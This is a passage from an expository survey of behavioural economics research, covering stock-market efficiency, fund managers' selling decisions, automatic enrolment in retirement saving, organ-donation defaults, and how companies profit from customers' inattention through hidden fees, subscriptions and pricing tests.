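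They accept that the first claim is roughly true. Most mutual funds, which pool savers' money and pay a manager to choose investments, earn less than an index fund that buys every share in proportion to the company's size. According to the financial research firm Morningstar, the typical manager of American shares does slightly better than the market before costs and slightly worse after them. The costs add up over longer periods. The index company S&P reported in its scorecard for 2024 that about nine in ten funds that picked large American companies trailed the index over fifteen years. Some researchers have found a minority of managers who repeatedly beat the market even after costs, but savers have trouble identifying them in advance.

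The average professional investor's failure to beat the market is the rational side's best evidence from finance, and it is useful to anyone with savings. However, it is weaker evidence about prices than it looks. All investors together own the whole market, so on average they must earn the market return before costs and less after costs. That would be true even if prices were absurd. The fact that so few professionals beat the average at other investors' expense does count in favour of efficiency.

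Even large errors in prices can be difficult to exploit. Suppose the stock market is 30% too high and the error shrinks slowly, lowering returns by 3 percentage points a year. Annual returns typically have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the average return over n years has a standard error of 18/√n. The 3-point shortfall would reach twice the standard error, the usual threshold for significance, only after 144 years. An investor who was right about the error would be unable to prove it in a lifetime, and clients would probably withdraw their money long before then. Lawrence Summers argued similarly in 1986 that the standard tests of market efficiency could easily miss large and lasting errors.

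### Whether prices are correct

Robert Shiller tested the second claim in 1981. If a share price is the best available forecast of the present value of future dividends, then the value that investors eventually receive, P*, equals the price, P, plus a forecast error, e. A good forecast makes no predictable errors, so e is uncorrelated with P, and

variance of P* = variance of P + variance of e.

If share prices are rational forecasts of value, they should vary less than the values they forecast, just as sensible forecasts of tomorrow's temperature vary less than the temperature itself. Shiller used American share prices and dividends going back to the 1870s and found that prices moved five to thirteen times too much.

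Critics soon challenged Shiller's test. Allan Kleidon argued in 1986 that it was unreliable because it wrongly assumed that dividends fluctuate around a steady trend. In the same year, Terry Marsh and Robert Merton pointed out that managers deliberately keep dividends smooth. If a company raises its dividend only gradually after its prospects improve, its dividends can vary little over a century even though its value has changed a great deal. The data can then violate Shiller's inequality even if every price was correct.

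These objections were serious, and Shiller's original figures should be treated with caution. He and John Campbell then developed tests that did not depend on a steady trend and still found that dividends explained only part of the movement in prices. They also found in 1988 that when prices are high relative to dividends and earnings, returns over the following years tend to be low. Investors may accept lower returns in good times because they are less worried about risk, in which case both the high prices and the low returns are rational. Or they may be too optimistic. Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal (2008) showed that such patterns would have been little help to an investor forecasting returns at the time. This fits the claim that markets are hard to beat, but it does not show what causes the price swings. Fama and Shiller shared a Nobel prize in 2013, although their work pointed to different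 conclusions.

The same dispute arose over individual shares. In 1985 Werner De Bondt and Thaler took shares on the New York Stock Exchange from 1926 to 1982 and formed groups of the 35 that had done best and the 35 that had done worst over several years. Over the next three years, the past losers beat the market by 19.6% on average and the past winners trailed it by about 5%. De Bondt and Thaler proposed that investors overreact, becoming too gloomy about companies with a run of bad news and too keen on those with a run of good news, and that prices later correct.

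Other researchers soon confirmed the pattern, so the argument turned to its cause. Companies that have lost most of their value are often small and close to failure, and investors may require a higher return to hold them. Fama and Kenneth French showed in 1996 that the gap largely disappears after allowing for the high average returns of small companies and of companies whose shares are cheap relative to their assets. This establishes risk as the cause only if those high returns are a reward for risk. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had found in 1994 that cheap shares did not do noticeably worse than others in recessions or market slumps, as risky shares should. Any test of whether prices are correct also tests an assumption about how much return investors should require for risk, so either side can keep its position by changing that assumption.

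Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman found in 1993 that shares that have outperformed tend to keep doing so over periods of three to twelve months. Behavioural economists explain this as underreaction to news, the opposite of overreaction. Fama objected in 1998 that chance might explain both if they are about equally common. A stronger point in favour of markets is that many patterns fade once investors know about them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published predictors of share returns and found that their average profit fell by 58% after publication. They estimated that statistical flukes accounted for no more than 26% of the original profits, and the rest of the fall suggests that investors read the research and traded on it.

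### Limits to arbitrage

In a few cases, two prices are inconsistent whatever the amount of risk. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of Palm, its handheld-computer subsidiary, and planned to give the remaining Palm shares to its own shareholders later that year. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about 1.5 Palm shares, so it should have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. Thaler and Imas report that Palm closed at $95 on the first day, which made the Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share worth about $145, but 3Com closed at $82. Investors were valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with about $10 a share in cash, at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion.

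In theory, arbitrage should remove such a gap immediately. A trader buys 3Com shares and sells Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares and selling them. When 3Com hands over its Palm shares to its shareholders, the trader returns them to the lender and keeps the difference. But only a small fraction of Palm's shares were on the market, and traders who wanted to borrow them had to pay heavily or could not find any. The gap lasted about two months.

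Arbitrage can also fail when shares are easy to borrow. Shleifer and Vishny pointed out in 1997 that professional traders mostly use other people's money. If a fund bets against a mispriced share and the mispricing grows, the fund loses money, and its clients may withdraw just when the opportunity is best. A fund that foresees this will bet cautiously from the start. It is still not rare for the same asset to sell at two different prices. Thaler and Imas note that shares in the chipmaker TSMC have sold at substantially different prices in Taiwan and New York. Cases like Palm prove that prices can be badly wrong, but they can't show how often, because most shares have no equivalent asset to compare them with.

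### Selling winners and keeping losers

Researchers can use investors' trading records to test for departures from rationality without knowing what a share is really worth. Terrance Odean (1998) examined 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker from 1987 to 1993. On days when investors sold something, they sold 14.8% of the shares on which they had a gain and 9.8% of those on which they had a loss. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman had named this habit the disposition effect in 1985. It raises investors' tax bills, because they pay tax on gains and can deduct losses. Over the next year, the winners that investors sold did better than the losers they kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points, so the losers' later returns did not justify keeping them.

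The usual explanation is prospect theory, with the purchase price as the reference point. An investor with a loss takes risks to break even, while one with a gain avoids them. Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong showed in 2009 that the theory sometimes predicts the opposite behaviour. The explanation works better if people feel a gain or loss mainly when they sell, as mental accounting suggests. The behaviour is well established among private investors, but they are the least expert people in the market.

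### A test on professional investors

*Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) studied professional fund managers, using daily records for 783 portfolios from a company that monitors managers for pension funds and other large clients. The portfolios were worth $573 million on average, and the managers made 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales between 2000 and 2016. They beat their benchmarks by an average of 2.6% a year.

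The researchers compared each share a manager bought with one picked at random from the manager's existing holdings. For each sale, they asked what would have happened if the manager had kept that share and sold a random holding instead. If the share sold later rose by 10% and the average holding rose by 9.2%, the sale cost the client 0.8% of the money involved. The comparison is fair because the manager could always have made the random trade.

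After a year, the shares that managers bought had beaten the random alternative by nearly 1.2 percentage points, but their sales had done 0.8 points worse than random ones. The result held when the researchers adjusted for risk in different ways, left out small or hard-to-trade shares, and ignored the first week after each trade. The 0.8-point loss applies only to the money traded. Based on the relationship the researchers found between selling and overall returns, it corresponds to roughly 0.2% of a portfolio a year, or about $1 million for the average portfolio.

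Managers were over 50% more likely to sell their best and worst performers than shares with middling returns. This differs from the disposition effect, since they sold big losers as readily as big winners. Among these extreme performers, they tended to sell positions they had never built up, and those sales accounted for much of the harm to returns. Past returns had little influence on what they bought. Taxes can't explain the pattern, because almost all the portfolios were tax-exempt, and managers were more likely to sell the same share from a portfolio in which its return stood out.

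The researchers' explanation is that managers focus their attention on buying and use a shortcut for selling. One manager called selling "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". If attention is the problem, managers should sell better when something makes them think about a share they own. Earnings announcements do this on dates fixed in advance. Sales on those days did better than sales on other days by more than 1.5 percentage points a year and beat the random alternative, while purchases performed no differently on those days. New information in the announcements may partly explain the better sales, but information alone should have improved purchases too. The same managers also sold worst in the periods when they relied most on extreme returns.

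These managers had the ability to sell well, years of practice and a strong financial incentive, yet they did worse than they would have by selling at random. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues suggest that they got too little feedback to notice. Standard performance reports track the shares in a portfolio, so managers can easily see a bad purchase but not how a share performs after they sell it. One manager described deleting the names of sold companies from the list of shares to research.

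## Default rules, above all in retirement saving, since 1998

The fund managers seem to have sold badly because they gave selling little thought. Many employees give their pensions little thought too, so the default, the outcome they get by doing nothing, can matter a lot. Since the late 1990s, employers and governments have been changing the default from not saving to saving. This is the best-known use of behavioural economics in policy. Early studies found very large effects on who joins a pension plan, but the long-run effect on savings now looks modest.

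Most of the evidence comes from the 401(k), the standard American workplace pension account. Employees choose what share of their pay goes into it, and usually owe no income tax on that money until they withdraw it. Many employers add a matching contribution, for example 50 cents for every dollar the employee puts in, up to 6% of pay.

### Why a default should hardly matter

*The Importance of Default Options for Retirement Saving Outcomes* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2009) starts from standard theory's prediction that a default should have little effect if it is easy to change. With the match just described, an employee who earns $40,000 and contributes 6% gets $1,200 a year from the employer, and signing up takes perhaps an hour. The theory predicts that employees who want to save will sign up, and those who don't will opt out if the employer enrolls them, so the default should not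 change who saves.

### The company that switched in 1998

On 1 April 1998 a large American health-care and insurance company began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Before that, employees had to sign up to join. The company put 3% of new employees' pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they declined, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before the switch with people hired in the year after, looking at each group when its members had been at the company for 3 to 15 months.

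| | Hired before | Hired after |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Employees in the plan, pay group with the lowest rate | 13% | 80% |
| Average contribution of those in the plan | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| Average over all employees | 2.7% of pay | 3.8% of pay |

The last row multiplies the first by the third. Participation more than doubled, but average saving rose by only about 1% of pay, because the default also led some people to contribute less than they otherwise would have. Three-quarters of the participants hired after the switch contributed exactly 3%. Madrian and Shea calculated that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. The new participants also invested cautiously, with 80% of their contributions going into the money market fund, whereas earlier employees had put about 70% into shares. In the 2001 version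 of the paper, which Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes, Madrian and Shea warned that within a few years total savings could be lower than under an ordinary plan.

The company had also abolished a one-year wait to join the plan, but this does not appear to have contributed to the rise. Among employees who had to sign up for themselves, about 49% had joined after 15 to 27 months, whether or not they had faced the full wait.

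### Why people stay where they are put

Present bias is a plausible explanation for the effect of defaults, since joining a plan is a chore today and the pension comes decades later. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, describe a 2001 survey at a large employer in which 68% of employees said they saved too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Another company initially required new employees to state by a deadline how much they wanted to save, with no default. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher than when the company later let people sign up in their own time, and participation under the voluntary system took two and a half years to reach the same level. Many people evidently wanted to join but were putting it off.

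Deciding how to save also takes effort. Employees at Madrian and Shea's company had to choose one of 15 contribution rates and divide the money among nine funds. When two large employers let employees tick a single box to accept a preset rate and fund mix, participation among those who had not yet joined rose by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months.

Some people may take the default as advice. Madrian and Shea found evidence for this among longer-serving employees, whom the company never enrolled automatically. Those who signed up after the company began automatically enrolling new employees were much more likely to choose the default money market fund than those who had signed up before. Inertia can't explain the difference, because both groups had to choose a fund for themselves.

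Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested explanations for the effect of defaults in an experiment with employees in Afghanistan. Enrolling people by default raised participation in a savings account by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching payment did. They attribute most of the effect to present bias and to the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save.

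The rational-choice model can explain some of this inertia if opting out has a cost. Earlier researchers estimated that the cost would need to be thousands of dollars. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, puts it at about $250, because people who miss a year of contributions can save more later and so lose less by waiting. That is still a lot for filling in a short form, but it is more plausible than the earlier estimates.

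The best default contribution rate depends on why people stick with the default. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) showed this in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, using models with opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. They found reasonably robust arguments for setting the default at either the highest rate the employer will match or zero.

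### Save More Tomorrow

A default contribution rate of 3% leaves many people saving too little for a comfortable retirement. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a plan in which employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. Agreeing is easy because the sacrifice comes later. Take-home pay need not fall, so the higher contribution is less likely to feel like a loss, and inertia keeps people in the plan once they have joined.

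At the first company to try the Save More Tomorrow plan, 78% of the employees who received the offer joined, and 80% of those were still in the plan at the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. But employees chose to join rather than being assigned at random, and some of those who joined would have saved more without the plan.

Benartzi and Thaler (2013) reported that about three-quarters of automatic plans started people at just 3%, and argued for automatic escalation, in which contributions rise each year. With Ehud Peleg, they had found that take-up rose from about 25% to about 85% when escalation became the default. But most of their data ended before the first increase was due, so they could see who had opted out in advance but not whether contributions went up.

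### Automatic contributions and tax breaks in Denmark

Governments more often encourage saving through the tax system. The United States spends over $100 billion a year on tax subsidies for retirement accounts, according to Chetty and colleagues, who used Danish records to find out whether such subsidies work. Those records also cover wealth held outside pensions, so the researchers could distinguish new saving from money moved from other accounts.

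Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2014) analysed 41 million observations in *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts*. In 1999 Denmark reduced the subsidy on one type of pension account for high earners. Most of those affected did not change their contributions, and those who did mainly moved the money elsewhere. Each dollar the government spent on subsidies raised total saving by about 1 cent. When contributions rose automatically because people moved to an employer with a more generous pension, people offset only about 30% of the increase by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers classed 85% of people as passive savers, who don't respond to subsidies but whose savings grow when contributions are made for them.

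One result is per dollar of public spending and the other per dollar of contributions, but the gap between them is too wide for this to matter much. A more important limitation is that Danish employees mostly could not refuse the contributions, whereas Americans can opt out and can take the money when they change jobs.

American employers also encourage saving with matching contributions worth $250 billion a year. In *Improving 401(k) Matches Using Hypothetical Choices*, Carranza, Choukhmane and colleagues (2026) find that employees' contributions hardly respond to the match rate, and that unconditional employer contributions don't lead employees to save less. The second finding fits the Danish pattern.

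### From company practice to law

The US Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged employers to adopt automatic enrolment and automatic contribution increases. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 to use both from 2025. These plans must start people at between 3% and 10% of pay and raise the rate by one percentage point a year until it reaches at least 10%. Older plans are exempt, as are new and very small businesses. In 2019, 40% of private-sector workers who took part in a 401(k) or similar plan were in one with automatic enrolment. At the end of 2023, 59% of the plans run by the investment company Vanguard had automatic enrolment.

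Britain made automatic enrolment compulsory for employers, starting with the largest in October 2012, though employees can still leave. The Department for Work and Pensions reported that participation among eligible employees rose from 55% in 2012 to 88% in 2021. The minimum contribution rose from 2% to 5% and then 8% of qualifying earnings, but opt-outs did not rise significantly. This suggests inertia, though employees also had more reason to stay, because the employer's share, which leavers give up, had grown from 1% to 3%. Italy, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland and Turkey also have national automatic enrolment schemes.

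### How the early estimate shrank

In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues, several of whom had done the early research on automatic enrolment, re-examined the American evidence over a longer period. They studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment or escalation between 2003 and 2011 for new employees only, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Four introduced enrolment alone, two added escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and three introduced both at once.

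Earlier studies had mostly looked at people who were still with the company, but many new employees leave within a year or two. Choi and colleagues included those who left as well as those who stayed. For each person, they calculated the balance on leaving, assuming a constant investment return of 5% a year, and converted it into the steady contribution rate that would have produced the same balance with no employer money and no withdrawals. They followed contributions for five years and simulated the rest for people who stayed longer. Their steady-state estimate assumes that people who leave will behave the same way in every later job, under the same pension rules.

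The calculation becomes more realistic with each row of the table below. The figures are increases in saving as a share of pay, adjusted for differences between the two groups in age, sex, salary and length of service.

| Calculation | Enrolment | Escalation added | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year projected forward, 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82% | 3.50% |
| First year projected forward, actual acceptance | 2.20% | 0.82% | 3.12% |
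| Five years of actual contributions | 1.84% | 0.66% | 2.41% |
| Less employer money forfeited on leaving | 1.48% | 0.60% | 1.84% |
| Less withdrawals | 0.62% | 0.23% | 0.81% |

For someone earning $40,000, the first estimate of the effect of automatic enrolment is equivalent to $880 a year. It falls to $736 because employees who have to sign up gradually do so and raise their contributions. People are also less passive than the early work suggested. At companies that used only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice.

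The gain then falls to $592 because of vesting rules, which let an employer take back some or all of its matching contributions if an employee leaves too soon. The last and largest drop, to $248, occurs because people cash out savings when they leave a job. On average, leavers took 42% of their balance in cash, and a uniform loss of that size would have reduced the gain only to about $340. The gain fell further because automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, and leavers took nearly all the money in accounts under $1,000 as cash. Employers could close accounts of that size and send the owner a cheque.

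Over 40 years on the same salary, with a 5% return, an extra $880 a year would grow to about $106,000 and an extra $248 to about $30,000. Saving the extra $248, or 0.62% of pay, means saving about a fifth more than the comparison group did. The resulting $30,000 is useful but won't transform anyone's retirement.

Participation figures can be misleading. At one of the companies, automatic enrolment raised the share of current employees contributing by 72 percentage points in the first month they were eligible. But the default was only 2% of pay, and about four in five new employees left within five years. The final gain in saving was 0.17% of pay.

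Escalation did worse because far fewer people accepted it than the 85% who did in the earlier work. Across a wider group of 21 plans, 43% of employees still at the company accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some of the others had already reached the plan's maximum, but even among people below it the figures were 54%, 48% and 39%. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their contributions at a similar pace anyway. Acceptance is higher in Vanguard's plans, at 60% or more. When Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's rates and assumed that none of the additional increases would have happened otherwise, the gain from escalation rose to 0.87%.

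The escalation figure is the least secure. It is based on two companies, and would be 0.7% instead of 0.2% without adjustments for age, pay and other factors. It was 0.3% in the August 2024 version, which NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024) summarises. The enrolment result has better support. Choukhmane, using data from over 100 American plans and a British survey, also found large gains after 12 months and modest ones after 36, although automatic enrolment made savings more equal. In an earlier summary of his work, he predicted a negligible effect on long-run wealth except among the lowest earners.

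### New savings and new debt

People whose take-home pay falls may borrow to make up the difference, and their pension accounts would not show the debt. Beshears and colleagues first looked for such borrowing among civilian employees of the US Army, by linking pension records to credit files. After four years, automatic enrolment had added 4.1% of a year's pay to total contributions, with no significant change in credit scores or most types of debt.

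A larger British study did find some borrowing. The government had assigned starting dates at random to employers with fewer than 30 staff. Each month of automatic enrolment raised pension contributions by £32 to £38 and unsecured debt, such as credit-card balances, by £7, so new debt offset about a fifth of the new saving. The Army result was too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. Automatic enrolment also slightly improved credit scores and reduced loan defaults, so the borrowing does not seem to have caused people financial trouble. They also became more likely to have a mortgage, but since people with a mortgage also own a home, the effect on their overall wealth is unclear.

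### Whether the policies still help

In a talk reported in PLANSPONSOR's *Are Auto Features Falling Short of Expectations?*, Laibson called the automatic features "a net positive for our workers" but said they were not producing long-run wealth. A worker whose contribution rate has risen automatically from 3% to 6% often goes back to 3% on changing jobs. He suggested higher starting rates and a database that would show a new employer what a worker had been contributing. Beshears and colleagues suggest restricting withdrawals before retirement while helping people build separate emergency savings.

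Withdrawals may still help people. Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, points out that a few thousand dollars may be very welcome to someone between jobs. If so, the 0.62% figure understates the overall benefit of automatic enrolment, though it still reflects how little the policy adds to pensions.

In *The Edlin factor strikes again*, a 2025 post on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman says the remaining effect is still impressive, but a correspondent replies that missing the effect by a factor of four is a serious error. That criticism is fair to anyone who projected first-year results over a whole career, but less fair to Madrian and Shea, who warned from the start that defaults could hold savings down. Automatic enrolment also costs little, so even a small gain can justify it.

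### Organ donation

Organ donation is the other famous case, and there too the default has changed people's recorded status more than the final outcome. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be donors. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. The gap between countries was even wider. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12% were registered as donors, while in Austria, where people had to opt out, 99.98% counted as having consented.

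Actual donations differed far less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule was associated with about 16% more donors, after allowing for other differences between countries. Adam Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found 20.3 deceased donors per million people under opt-out rules and 15.4 under opt-in rules, a difference that could have been due to chance. Comparisons between countries can mislead, because countries with different rules also differ in their hospitals and attitudes. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024) therefore followed five countries that switched to opt-out, and found no increase in deceased donations.

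One reason is that doctors in most opt-out countries still ask the family, and the person who died may not have opted out only because they never thought about it. Hospitals also have to identify possible donors in time, since few people die in circumstances that allow donation. Spain has had the world's highest donation rate for most of the past three decades. It passed an opt-out law in 1979, but its rate rose sharply only after 1989, when it began placing trained transplant coordinators in hospitals. Over the next twenty years, the rate went from 14 to 34 donors per million people. Rafael Matesanz, who built that system, called presumed consent "a distraction" in an article he co-wrote in 2010.

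## How companies use customers' mistakes, and how the law has responded

A gym or a streaming service can keep people paying for something they no longer want by using the same inertia that employers can use to keep people saving for a pension. In theory, competition should limit this, because a rival could point out the mistake, offer a fairer deal and take the customers.

### Hidden prices and competition

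*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why a rival may gain nothing by telling customers about hidden charges. In its example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply, and guests spend another $20 on extras such as parking and room service, which are assumed for simplicity to cost the hotel nothing. If guests ignore the extras when they choose a hotel, competition pushes the room price down to $80, where the hotel breaks even.

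Suppose a second hotel charges $100 with free extras and advertises to warn people about the first hotel's charges. A guest who sees the warning can avoid those charges, for instance by taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking. If that inconvenience is worth $10 to the guest, the first hotel's $80 room effectively costs $90, which is still less than $100. The second hotel's advertising therefore teaches its rival's customers to avoid the extras but doesn't win their business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

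Companies profit from this mistake only where competition is weak. If three-quarters of hotel guests ignore the extras, the average guest spends $15 on them, so competition sets the room price at $85. Careless guests pay $105 in total, while careful ones pay $85 and put up with $10 of nuisance. The hotel only covers its costs, and the careless guests subsidise the careful ones.

Hiding the price stops being worthwhile when enough guests are careful. If only a quarter ignore the extras, a hidden charge of $20 brings in an average of $5 per guest. An openly advertised charge of $10 is just low enough for everyone to pay it, so it brings in $10 per guest. In this example, hiding the price brings in more only if over half of guests ignore the extras.

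The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that firms would compete by advertising low total costs. But Gabaix and Laibson note that a printer's ink costs ten times as much as the machine over its life, and in one survey only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Customers learn, and bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have had an account. However, new customers keep arriving, and firms keep inventing new charges.

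### Fees shown at the checkout

Even careful customers cannot learn to avoid a compulsory booking fee. Customers also see the full price before they pay, and in the rational-choice model it should hardly matter whether they see it on the first page or the last.

In August 2015 the ticket-resale site StubHub tested late disclosure of fees on several million American visitors. Half saw prices that included all fees from the start, while the other half saw the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, only at the checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues, some of whom had worked for StubHub or its then owner, eBay, analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020). Visitors who saw the fees late spent 21% more on average. They were 14% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought chose seats that cost about 6% more.

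The browsing records show that the difference arose before the checkout, because people who saw the fees late were 19% more likely to select a ticket. Of those who reached the checkout, only 19% bought, compared with 33% of people who had seen the fees earlier. Many did change their minds, but not enough to offset the larger number who had reached the checkout. Showing fees late also makes comparison tedious, because a buyer has to take each ticket to the checkout to see its full price. Experience reduced the effect a little. Late fees raised spending by 22% among new users and by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times.

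StubHub had already run a smaller test in 2012, showing full prices for 33 of 99 football matches. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those matches, although the estimate was only marginally significant. The company nevertheless switched the whole site to full prices in 2014, while competitors such as Ticketmaster showed their fees late. After the 2015 experiment it switched back. A firm that showed full prices from the start apparently had as little to gain in this market as in the hotel example.

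The effect does not appear everywhere. Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues studied 34,000 online customers of a German cinema that delayed showing its surcharge for 3D films. More people began a purchase, but more of them dropped out, and sales were the same. A late fee was more likely to confuse StubHub's customers, who were choosing among many seats at different prices, than the cinema's, who were mostly deciding whether to see one film.

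### Gyms and forgotten subscriptions

Some customers understand the price but misjudge their own behaviour. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) tracked 7,752 members of three New England gyms, using the cards that members handed in at each visit. Members could pay by the visit, take a monthly contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled, or take an annual contract that ended unless they renewed it.

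Gym members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over their whole membership they paid about $1,400 and could have saved $600 of it. Most members in the data paid less than this group, many because an employer subsidised them.

Gym members on an $80 monthly contract predicted 9.5 visits a month but made 4.2. At $10 a visit, 9.5 visits would have cost $95, but 4.2 would have cost only $42. Members also waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit before cancelling. Those on monthly contracts paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. People who know they lack self-control might reasonably choose a flat fee so that each visit feels free, but this doesn't explain why members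 overestimated their visits. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the results, but not the wrong predictions. Naive present bias, where people expect more self-control than they turn out to have, explains nearly all the results.

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large American payment-card network to find out how many people would keep their subscriptions if they had to decide. When a card expires or is stolen, the customer usually has to give the seller new card details, and so has to choose whether to continue. For all ten subscription services in the study, cancellations jumped in the month the card was replaced.

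The researchers used two models to convert these jumps into revenue estimates. In the first, people forget about their subscriptions, and a subscriber has an 18% chance of making an active decision in an average month, or about one decision every five or six months. Under this model, inertia raises revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200% across the services. In the second model, people pay attention every month but find cancelling a nuisance, and the average increase is 120%.

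The size of these figures depends on assuming that the same people would have signed up anyway. Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain ran an experiment with a European newspaper and found that fewer people took an offer if it renewed automatically, so some customers anticipate the trap. Some people also lapse by accident when a card expires. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months eventually resumed. Still, a jump in cancellations at all ten services is hard to explain unless many subscribers were paying for something they did not want enough to renew.

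### Prices ending in 99, and firms that get prices wrong

Shoppers tend to read $4.99 as closer to $4 than to $5. Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester (2003) tested this by having an American clothing company print different prices in different copies of its catalogue. The company sold about a third more of a dress at $39 than at $34, and about as many at $44 as at $34.

Strulov-Shlain (2023) measured the effect of prices ending in 99 using supermarket data on 3,500 products from 25 American chains. Raising such a price by one cent reduced sales as much as a rise of more than 20 cents normally would. All the chains used these prices, but less thoroughly than they should have. Once a price has reached $5, adding a few more cents loses few sales, so a shop should rarely charge $5.00 or $5.10. He estimated that the chains charged such prices often enough to lose between 1% and 4% of their potential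 gross profit.

The taxi app Lyft did not use 99-cent prices. List, then its chief economist, and three colleagues varied prices for 21 million passengers. About half of the fall in demand as fares rose happened at whole-dollar steps, such as from $13.99 to $14.00. They calculated that Lyft could earn an extra $160 million a year by adjusting its fares if customers kept responding in the same way, though this was the company's own projection.

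Firms also ignore differences between their shops. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) studied 73 American chains of food shops, drugstores and general stores, and found that most charged nearly the same prices in rich and poor areas. If a 1% price rise reduces sales by ε%, the most profitable price is

price = cost × ε / (ε − 1).

By that rule, a shop would charge $2.00 for an item that costs it $1 if ε is 2, and $1.50 if its customers are more sensitive to price and ε is 3. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that sensitivity varied enough between shops in the same chain to justify quite different prices, and estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million a year by ignoring this variation.

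In this example, a single price of $1.70 would lose one shop 3% of its profit on the item and the other 4%. A manager could easily miss losses of that size, and people in the industry told the researchers that chains often kept prices uniform out of habit or concern for the brand's image. Friedman argued that competition weeds out firms that stray far from the best price. The evidence fits his argument better when whole chains are compared, because differences in their average prices roughly match the formula. Competition seems to correct large errors but leave those that cost a few per cent of profit. Uniform pricing also means that poorer customers pay more than they would if each shop set its own price.

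### Experiments inside companies

Online companies can cheaply run randomised trials of a price or a message on their websites' visitors. In 2017, Ron Kohavi, who ran experiments at Microsoft, and the Harvard professor Stefan Thomke described one such test. A minor change in how the search engine Bing displayed advertisement headlines raised its revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States. The idea had been on a low-priority list for months. They also reported that only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing had positive results.

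Many companies also employ behavioural scientists to suggest ideas to test. In 2019 Priya Kamat and Candice Hogan, who worked on Uber's behavioural science team, reported that giving passengers more information while they waited for a shared ride reduced cancellations by 11%. Other ideas fail. List and colleagues ran an experiment at Uber with 1.5 million passengers whose rides had been late. An emailed apology did little to bring them back unless it included a coupon, and repeated apologies were worse than no apology.

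The broadest public evidence on sales messages comes from Qubit, a company that sold website-testing software. In 2017 its employees Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones combined 6,700 of its clients' experiments, and the accountancy firm PwC reviewed their method. These were the average changes in revenue per visitor:

| Change to the website | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Scarcity, such as "only 2 left" | +2.9% |
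| Social proof, such as "12 people bought this today" | +2.3% |
| Urgency, such as a countdown timer | +1.5% |
| Product recommendations | +0.4% |
| New button colours | about 0 |

Qubit was trying to sell its product and had an interest in good results, but these are modest, which makes them easier to believe. A 2.9% increase is worth having for a large shop, since it costs almost nothing. The increase doesn't prove that customers made a mistake, however, because if only two pairs of shoes are left, a rational shopper who wants a pair should hurry too.

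Companies also draw false conclusions from their own tests. Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte (2022) examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that about 70% of the changes tested had no effect. In 1,000 such tests, 700 changes would have no effect, but about 35 of them would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If the tests detected half of the 300 real effects, there would be 185 significant results, of which 19% would be false. Berman and Van den Bulte's own estimates range from 18% to 25%.

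Some firms have tried behavioural methods on their staff. Loss-averse people should work harder to keep a bonus they already have than to earn one of the same size. Tanjim Hossain and List (2012) tested this at a Chinese electronics factory by telling some workers that they had received a bonus and would lose it if they missed their target. The wording raised teams' output by about 1% compared with an ordinary bonus.

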